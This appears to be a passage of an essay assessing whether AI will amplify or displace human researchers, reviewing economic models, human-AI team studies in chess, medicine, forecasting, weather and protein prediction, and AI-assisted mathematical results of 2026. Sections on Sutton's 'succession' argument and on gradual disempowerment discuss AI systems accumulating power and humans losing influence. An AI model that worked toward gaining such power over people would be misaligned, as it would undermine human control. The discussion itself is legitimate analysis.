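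In the model, technology improves at a rate of *g*/β, where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grew by 30 per cent a year and β were 3, technology would improve by 10 per cent a year. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but it would be a steady rate rather than the explosion that Good predicted.

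The usual economic reply is that people could specialise and trade with the machines. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin give the example of humans trading with ants because the humans have better uses for their own time. Restrepo agrees that people would still earn wages, because their work would free computing power for other uses. But this doesn't reserve whole fields for people, because they may not be able to produce enough to meet demand, just as one village that specialises in cheese can't supply a whole continent.

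Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo had found that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but he calls this only an "intriguing possibility". It offers scientists little reassurance, because he counts science among the bottlenecks. In his model of science, he assumes that all scientific work is bottleneck work that machines can learn to do, so the model can't show whether machines will remain unable to do some of it. Restrepo discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic.

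Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (*Genius on Demand*, 2025) are more hopeful about the best human researchers. They imagine questions spread along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers can only extrapolate from the known answer, so they are useful for questions near it. "Geniuses", whether people or machines, can work out an answer to any question, but the resources this takes rise with the square of the question's distance *d* from the known answer. After subtracting these resources, a human genius's answer is worth 1 − η*d*² and a machine's is worth 1 − η<sub>AI</sub>*d*², where a smaller η means fewer resources are needed.

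The person's advantage over the machine is therefore (η<sub>AI</sub> − η)*d*². If η is 1 and η<sub>AI</sub> is 2, the advantage is only 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 but 0.25 at a distance of 0.5, the edge of the line. A manager with plenty of machines and few human geniuses should give the geniuses the most distant questions and the machines the rest. The machines then displace routine workers completely, unless the machines are so inefficient that they would be useless at the edge of the line.

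The manager still gives questions to human geniuses only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that η<sub>AI</sub> is never smaller than η. If machines became even slightly more efficient than people, the manager would have no reason to give people any questions. The paper provides no evidence that machines will remain less efficient. Even if they do, there may be too few human geniuses for people to remain the main producers of knowledge. If there are enough of them to answer a tenth of the questions, machines answer up to nine tenths.

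In Restrepo's model, as in that of Agrawal and colleagues, people do best to specialise in whatever takes the most computing power to replace. The models reach different conclusions because in Restrepo's, machines eventually do that work as well, whereas Agrawal and colleagues assume that the best people will always be at least as efficient as machines at answering the most distant questions.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, replies to Agrawal and colleagues that people would become redundant, as horses did, only if three conditions held at once:

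- AI can finish tasks without any human involvement.
- There is more computing power than there are problems to use it on.
- It costs too much to turn new needs into well-defined problems.

In radiology, AI doesn't meet the condition of working without people, because liability and the variety of real cases still require a person. Cheaper computing power wouldn't change that. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but Garicano reports that demand for them and their wages are at record highs. Garicano is mainly concerned with jobs, however. In one of his cases, people who know less than the AI are still employed because computing power is scarce, but they rely on AI for what they don't know, so they would keep their wages but no longer be the main producers of knowledge.

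Several objections concern how soon Restrepo's future could arrive. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing power will keep growing as he assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could also hold back growth. Machines may also be able to do a task long before they can do it more cheaply than people. One analysis of computer vision found that employing people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

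These are good reasons to expect delay, but they are weaker for research, because a single discovery can justify using a great deal of computing power and has to be made only once.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more general argument. He presents it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
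2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

In *The future of AI*, Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He adds that people should embrace it, but the four steps of his argument don't depend on that view.

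Including augmented humans makes Sutton's conclusion easier to defend but less informative. If augmented people became the most intelligent beings on Earth, they might still be the ones who know and decide, and that would be amplification. Vinge ran into the same difficulty when he wrote of people becoming their own successors. Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect that AI, rather than augmented people, will become the most intelligent.

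His point about political disagreement shows that stopping AI would be difficult, not impossible. Governments that agreed on little else phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry found affordable substitutes for them. A country that gave up superintelligence would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and it might be giving up a decisive advantage.

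Researchers might not need to understand intelligence to build it. Developers have already built capable systems without a complete theory of how they work, so succession could happen even if nobody ever explained intelligence. Sutton, however, thinks large language models are the wrong approach because they don't learn from experience as they go along, and he expects other methods to replace them.

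Games provide some evidence that machines won't stop at the human level. Patel points out that the program AlphaGo could beat any human player of Go, and that AlphaZero could then beat AlphaGo every time. It is less clear that machines will surpass people in subjects such as history, where no rule can score the answers.

The claim that intelligence brings power has the same weakness as the comparison with gorillas. It also gives no date, so if people still controlled every AI system in 2100, Sutton could say that not enough time had passed. Calling the outcome "inevitable" is justified only if four separate claims are all almost certain. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent, which is high enough to take seriously but far from certain.

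### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no machine tried to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody pays her to work. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century.

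If machines did most of the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and their choices as customers would count for less. A government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Managers or officials who resisted would lose out to those who went along. People might be richer than ever, at least for a while, even as they controlled a shrinking share of what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end with people unable to afford land, energy or food.

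They focus on the economy, culture and the state, but they suggest a similar argument applies to research. Governments pay for people to study immunology partly because they want vaccines and have no other way to get them. If machines could develop vaccines alone, a government could get them without needing anyone to understand them. Universities might still teach immunology to people who found it interesting, much as they teach ancient languages. But nobody's health would depend on it, and the subject would have to compete for money with everything else people enjoy.

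People may be able to keep more influence without working than this argument implies. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democratic governments take great care not to offend them. Norway earns a large part of its public revenue from oil and has remained democratic. These examples are only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. But they do show that laws and voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need.

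Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out conflict. He notes that in its account each change reinforces the others and society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition, although the history of technology is full of resistance and reversals. He thinks the paper treats technology as the main cause of social change and pays too little attention to what people believe and do about it.

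Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that pressure in one part of society would weaken resistance in another, and that AI could give governments new power over public opinion. But this is an argument about what might happen, and neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the opposition would be. Jedlička's historical examples show that people sometimes redirect a technology, but they don't show that people usually succeed.

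He adds that expectations can change events before the technology arrives. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He uses the term *social singularity* for the social upheaval that people might cause by expecting superintelligence. This upheaval could slow succession if frightened voters demanded strict limits on AI, but it could also speed succession up. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that they think machines will soon have. If a student decides not to become a microbiologist for that reason, one fewer person will be able to do the work, even if the machines turn out to be worse at it than she expected.

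## Do people still improve on the predictions of the best machines?

An employer who can get equally good predictions from a machine alone has little reason to pay a person to work with it. People are more secure in the work if they improve the machine's predictions. The stronger form of amplification therefore requires complementarity, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Complementarity is easier to test in prediction than in most research, because events eventually show which predictions were right.

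### When a second opinion helps

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a doctor and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. The AI is right with probability *a* and the doctor with probability *h*. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases she gets wrong than on other cases. When they agree, the team gives that answer. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the doctor picks the correct answer with probability *s*.

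Both are right with probability *ah*. They disagree with probability *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*), or *a* + *h* − 2*ah*. The team is therefore right with probability

*ah* + *s*(*a* + *h* − 2*ah*)

The team beats the AI alone only if the doctor settles disagreements better than she would by always siding with the AI. This means *s* must exceed *a*(1 − *h*) / (*a* + *h* − 2*ah*), the proportion of disagreements in which the AI is right. It is much easier for the team to beat the doctor alone, as the table shows for a doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time.

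| AI's accuracy | *s* needed to beat the doctor alone | *s* needed to beat the AI alone | Team's accuracy if the doctor settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 88% |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 92% |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.93 | 98% |

With the best of these AI systems, almost any way of settling disagreements between the doctor and the AI makes her better than she would be alone. But she improves on the AI only if she can spot its rare mistakes and almost never overrules it when it is right. Even if she always chose correctly between her answer and the AI's, she would improve on the AI by just three percentage points.

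In practice, errors often overlap, since a blurred X-ray can mislead both the doctor and the AI. They then disagree less often, and she has fewer chances to help. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats their errors. This could be a lasting reason to keep people involved, unless a second AI can supply the different errors more cheaply. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) studies this trade-off between accuracy and variety among language models.

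### Chess teams

Vinge suggested that teams of people and computers should play chess, and within five years they did. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, the world's top-rated player, met Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each had a computer beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

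In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Several grandmasters took part with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary computers at once. They were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply and which program to trust. In the model, they had a modest *h* and a high *s*. Kasparov concluded that weak players who used computers well could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a computer badly.

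Chess programs have improved enormously since this tournament, which people often cite as proof that humans and machines work best together. A player who overrules one of today's best programs usually picks a worse move. The international federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, still allows them to use programs. Nearly all of their top-level games now end in draws, so an expert who sees something the program missed can rarely turn it into a win.

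Within about two decades, people went from beating machines at chess to helping them play better to adding very little. Other fields won't necessarily follow, because in chess the player and the program both have all the relevant information, whereas a doctor may notice a patient's limp that nobody has recorded.

### Experiments with people and AI

Chess is a single case, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

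On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

On average, combining people with AI reduced performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27) and improved it when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

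Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Combinations outperformed the better partner when people were stronger (*g* = 0.46) and did worse than the better partner when AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

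The model gives a rough estimate if we assume that errors were independent. People judging reviews picked the right answer in about 60 per cent of the cases where either they or the AI, but not both, had it, but they needed 69 per cent to beat the AI. With birds, people managed about 86 per cent and needed only 61 per cent to beat their own unaided score. Someone who knows birds can apparently also tell when the AI has got one wrong. This is discouraging for amplification, because people may lose the ability to correct AI in exactly the fields where it overtakes them.

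These experiments mostly involved older systems that classified images or estimated risks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This doesn't show that the shortfall has grown since 2024, because the intervals overlap and the two sets of experiments differ. Leaving out unusual experiments also shrinks the shortfall to *g* = −0.20.

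Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where they handled different parts of the task. However, this comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers at each stage.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested AI alone. Many well-known studies of AI at work also lack that test. An cites a study of 5,179 customer-service agents, in which AI raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for the least skilled. The study didn't measure how well the AI would have handled the calls without the agents.

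### Medical diagnosis

Doctors are an important test case because they have years of training and are used to weighing second opinions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

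*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a better way for doctors to work with AI, in which each assessed a case independently and the AI then wrote a comparison of their views. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The trial had only 70 participants and couldn't reliably distinguish the teams' scores from the AI's, but it gave no sign that the doctors improved on the AI's performance.

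*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) did find complementarity between doctors and AI. The researchers combined more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with those of five language models, across 2,133 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than individual doctors, groups of doctors, individual models and groups of models. Doctors often supplied the correct diagnosis when the models missed it. A formula combined the answers, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI. People may know things that improve a prediction but still be bad at judging when to overrule the AI.

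All three studies used written cases, in which someone had already decided what information mattered. They therefore provide little evidence about the value of a doctor who examines the patient and decides what to ask. Newer models have also surpassed the ones these studies used, and a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for doctors to correct.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters of politics and economics give a probability that something will happen by a certain date. Tournaments often grade them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

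ForecastBench, a continually updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about future values of statistics such as share prices, while market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported an earlier result, with superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, and projected that AI systems would match them in November 2026.

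AI seems to have matched the best human forecasters sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for recent news, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

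However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The institute has to adjust statistically because people and the latest systems answered different questions, and it says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human record that has not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

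Market questions raise another difficulty, because the systems can see the current market price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that copies the price relies on the judgement of traders, so its score doesn't show how well it would predict without them.

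Live contests avoid the problem of the old baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

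Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they reached −0.26 that summer. The professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so a few people may still be better than any single machine.

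The people in such contests may be using AI themselves. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that top forecasters already use AI to find information, and that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. If the professionals use it too, then people with AI have only a narrow lead over AI alone, and that lead has almost disappeared.

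### People and AI forecasting together

Few studies have tested whether people improve an AI's forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best of three trained investors reached 0.45. Averaging that investor's ranking with the model's gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. Averaging the model's ranking with a second strong model's gave 0.77, although that small gain over the best model could be chance.

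Averaging is a crude kind of teamwork, since the investor couldn't question the model or point out something it had missed. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, let people work with AI on 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming multiplied Brier scores by 100 and sorted the 42 people who had AI into groups according to how they had used it:

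| Forecasters | Number | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI ("cyborgs") | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 3.5 |

The cyborgs did better than all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. They tended to explore what might make a forecast wrong, while the AI supplied data and base rates. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives.

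But there were only nine cyborgs, and their advantage over the average AI fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Ming sorted people after they had made their forecasts, so the result doesn't show that adopting the cyborgs' style could improve someone's forecasting. The average error for all 42 people with AI was about 13.6, hardly better than for people without AI and much worse than for AI alone. Ming says the cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but on these averages the market was slightly ahead. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

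There is better evidence that a crowd of people can improve an AI's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than prices in busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with those prices gave better results than the prices alone, so each must have contained information the other lacked. As in Zöller's study of diagnosis, a formula pooled many people's opinions, and no individual had to decide when to overrule the machine.

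People may keep an advantage longer on questions that rarely appear in tournaments, such as *conditional* questions about what would happen if something else happened first. One example is how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there expected it to improve gradually and thought it was still behind top superforecasters. Answering conditional questions well requires some idea of what causes what, so they are closer to explanation than ordinary forecasts are. AI forecasts over several years are also largely untested, because good AI forecasters haven't existed that long.

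### Weather

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A machine-learning model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It predicts the weather a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their model GraphCast could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

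Weather agencies now use such models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025. NOAA also combines forecasts from its machine-learned and physics-based models, and found that the combination beat either kind alone. Here two kinds of machine complement each other, though people wrote the physics into one of them.

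Even before machine learning arrived, human forecasters struggled to improve on the best computer forecasts. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared forecasts by staff at the American Weather Prediction Center with the computer forecasts available to them. For heavy rain the next day, the staff improved on two American models by 20 to 40 per cent and on the European model by 5 to 15 per cent. But they couldn't beat the best forecasts made by statistically combining several computer runs and correcting their usual errors. So the forecasters knew about the models' mistakes, but a program could learn much of what they knew.

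People's knowledge of physics still matters. Machine-learned models usually start from an estimate of the present weather that a physics-based model has helped to produce, and their training data come from a similar process. They also have trouble with events unlike those in the data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that the European physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than several machine-learned ones. Forecasts save the most lives in extreme weather, and a changing climate will produce more of it.

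It is less clear whether the better predictions have brought better explanations. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2024) tested the model Pangu-Weather on artificial situations, such as a patch of steady heating in the tropics. The model responded much as physics would predict, which suggests that it had learned some real relationships and that scientists could use it for quick experiments. Selz and Craig (2023) found that the same model did not reproduce the *butterfly effect*, in which tiny disturbances grow rapidly and eventually change the weather everywhere. In both studies, meteorologists used existing theory to judge the model and did not learn a new theory from it.

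### Proteins

AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, far outperformed every competitor in a blind test in 2020. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Scientists can now look up predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, most of which nobody has measured.

Experiments still improve on some of these predictions. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but some had parts of the protein arranged incorrectly, even where AlphaFold's confidence was very high. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, which the version they tested did not take into account.

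Combining predictions with measurements can also improve the predictions. In *Improved AlphaFold modeling with implicit experimental information*, Terwilliger, Poon and colleagues (2022) used experimental data to correct a predicted structure and gave the corrected structure back to AlphaFold as a guide. The next prediction improved even in places that the correction hadn't directly fixed. A biologist with experimental data can therefore get a better structure than AlphaFold would produce alone. But software made the corrections, so she contributed the measurement rather than her judgement of the structure. If robots could take the measurements too, the combination would work just as well without her.

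AlphaFold has done less to explain how proteins fold than to predict their final shapes. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Outeiral, Nissley and Deane compared the steps AlphaFold and seven other programs took to reach their answers with experimental evidence of how real proteins fold. The programs' steps predicted the folding pathway less well than a trivial rule based on features such as the protein's length. This isn't a fault in AlphaFold, because its designers built it to find the final shape.

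A biologist can still use a protein's predicted shape to explain other things, even if she doesn't know how the protein reached that shape. If she sees that a mutation has changed the place where a drug binds, she can work out why the drug stopped working and how a chemist might alter it.

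## Who did what in the mathematical discoveries of 2026?

Mathematics is a good place to test whether AI is amplifying people or replacing them, because a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can often check it. During 2026, AI systems went from answering test questions to helping prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics. People chose nearly all the problems, but how much else they did varied widely between results.

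### From test questions to open problems

In February, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already found the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week so that no AI system could have learned them. OpenAI judged that five of its model's answers were probably correct. It had at first counted a sixth, which turned out to be wrong. Google DeepMind reported six correct answers, based on the majority verdict of experts, who disagreed about one of them. The organisers gave no official scores in that round. People had already chosen, answered and understood all ten questions, so the exercise tested only whether machines could find the answers. It also showed that experts can disagree about whether a proof in ordinary prose is complete.

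On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős that no person had settled. Erdős conjectured that as points are added to a flat sheet, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

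The *Jacobian conjecture* was settled in July. It concerns maps made from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes this map. Its *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that polynomials can undo any such map whose determinant is a constant other than zero.

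Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. The model was working on the problem during the football World Cup final on 19 July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the answer. Checking the answer is much easier than finding it, because it only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that Anthropic had released the model to the public a few weeks earlier, so other mathematicians could have tried the same thing.

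### Encouragement from a non-mathematician

In August somebody with no mathematical training prompted Claude to prove a new theorem about prime numbers. The theorem concerns the *Riemann zeta function*, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and gives another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2 and therefore lies on one vertical line. The zeros determine how the primes are spread out, so this *Riemann hypothesis* implies that the number of primes below any limit stays close to a known estimate. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros lie on the line.

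Anthropic describes how its employee Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents while he mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the figure from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

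The new argument combines several earlier mathematicians' methods. Roughly speaking, zeros on the line contribute positively to a certain expression, and zeros off the line contribute negatively. Claude used an inequality to show that many contributions must be positive. Similarly, if a list of numbers adds up to 6 and their squares add up to 12, at least three of the numbers must be positive, because two numbers whose squares total 12 or less can't add up to more than about 4.9.

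Claude's subagents reviewed the proof, and two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied it. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude seemed to have provided one. But he saw no way to get from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, because they could be a vanishingly small share of the infinitely many zeros.

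People could understand this result and extend it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an October paper by Knausgård that raises the figure to 67.35 per cent.

This is also the one case in which an AI system partly chose its own question. Sumner asked about the hypothesis, and Claude turned to the proportion of zeros on the line. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took this as further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve problems people give it. But Claude didn't invent the question, which was already well known.

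### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had shown that a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI said about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

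The agents used an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years studying *forcing*, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had taken up their approach about a year before the announcement, together with Alpöge and Anthropic's models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when, according to Scientific American, they proved that the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down. Buckmaster made the result public hours before OpenAI's announcement.

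Buckmaster later alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI's agents had also solved only the forced version of the problem. A breakdown caused by a smooth force counts as a solution under the Clay Institute's official problem statement, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down on its own. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution that Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

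Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that both groups relied on Lean. OpenAI stated its result fully in that language, but its prose proof differed from the formal one in places. Where they differ, the computer check supports the formal version but does not verify the prose that people read.

### Hundreds of papers at once

OpenAI released hundreds of results together on 6 October, but counts differ. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) gives 722 manuscripts, another count gives 719, and Understanding AI gives 706. Withdrawn papers may explain some of the difference. HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii* gives 377, apparently because it counts problems solved rather than manuscripts. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

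One of the most important discoveries was a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which requires only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some number smaller than 1. One of OpenAI's papers proved this for 7/8, whereas the full hypothesis needs 1/2. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see such a proof in his lifetime. Researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says that people had toyed with many of these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together.

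Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In these cases people did little more than choose a problem and publish the answer.

Others then used AI to build on the release, with more human involvement. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives a different proof. Its author had the idea, OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version, and the author improved it.

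### What a computer check establishes

A proof in Lean is a computer program, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this differs from having one AI check another's work. A language model works statistically and can make mistakes, while the kernel applies fixed rules. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

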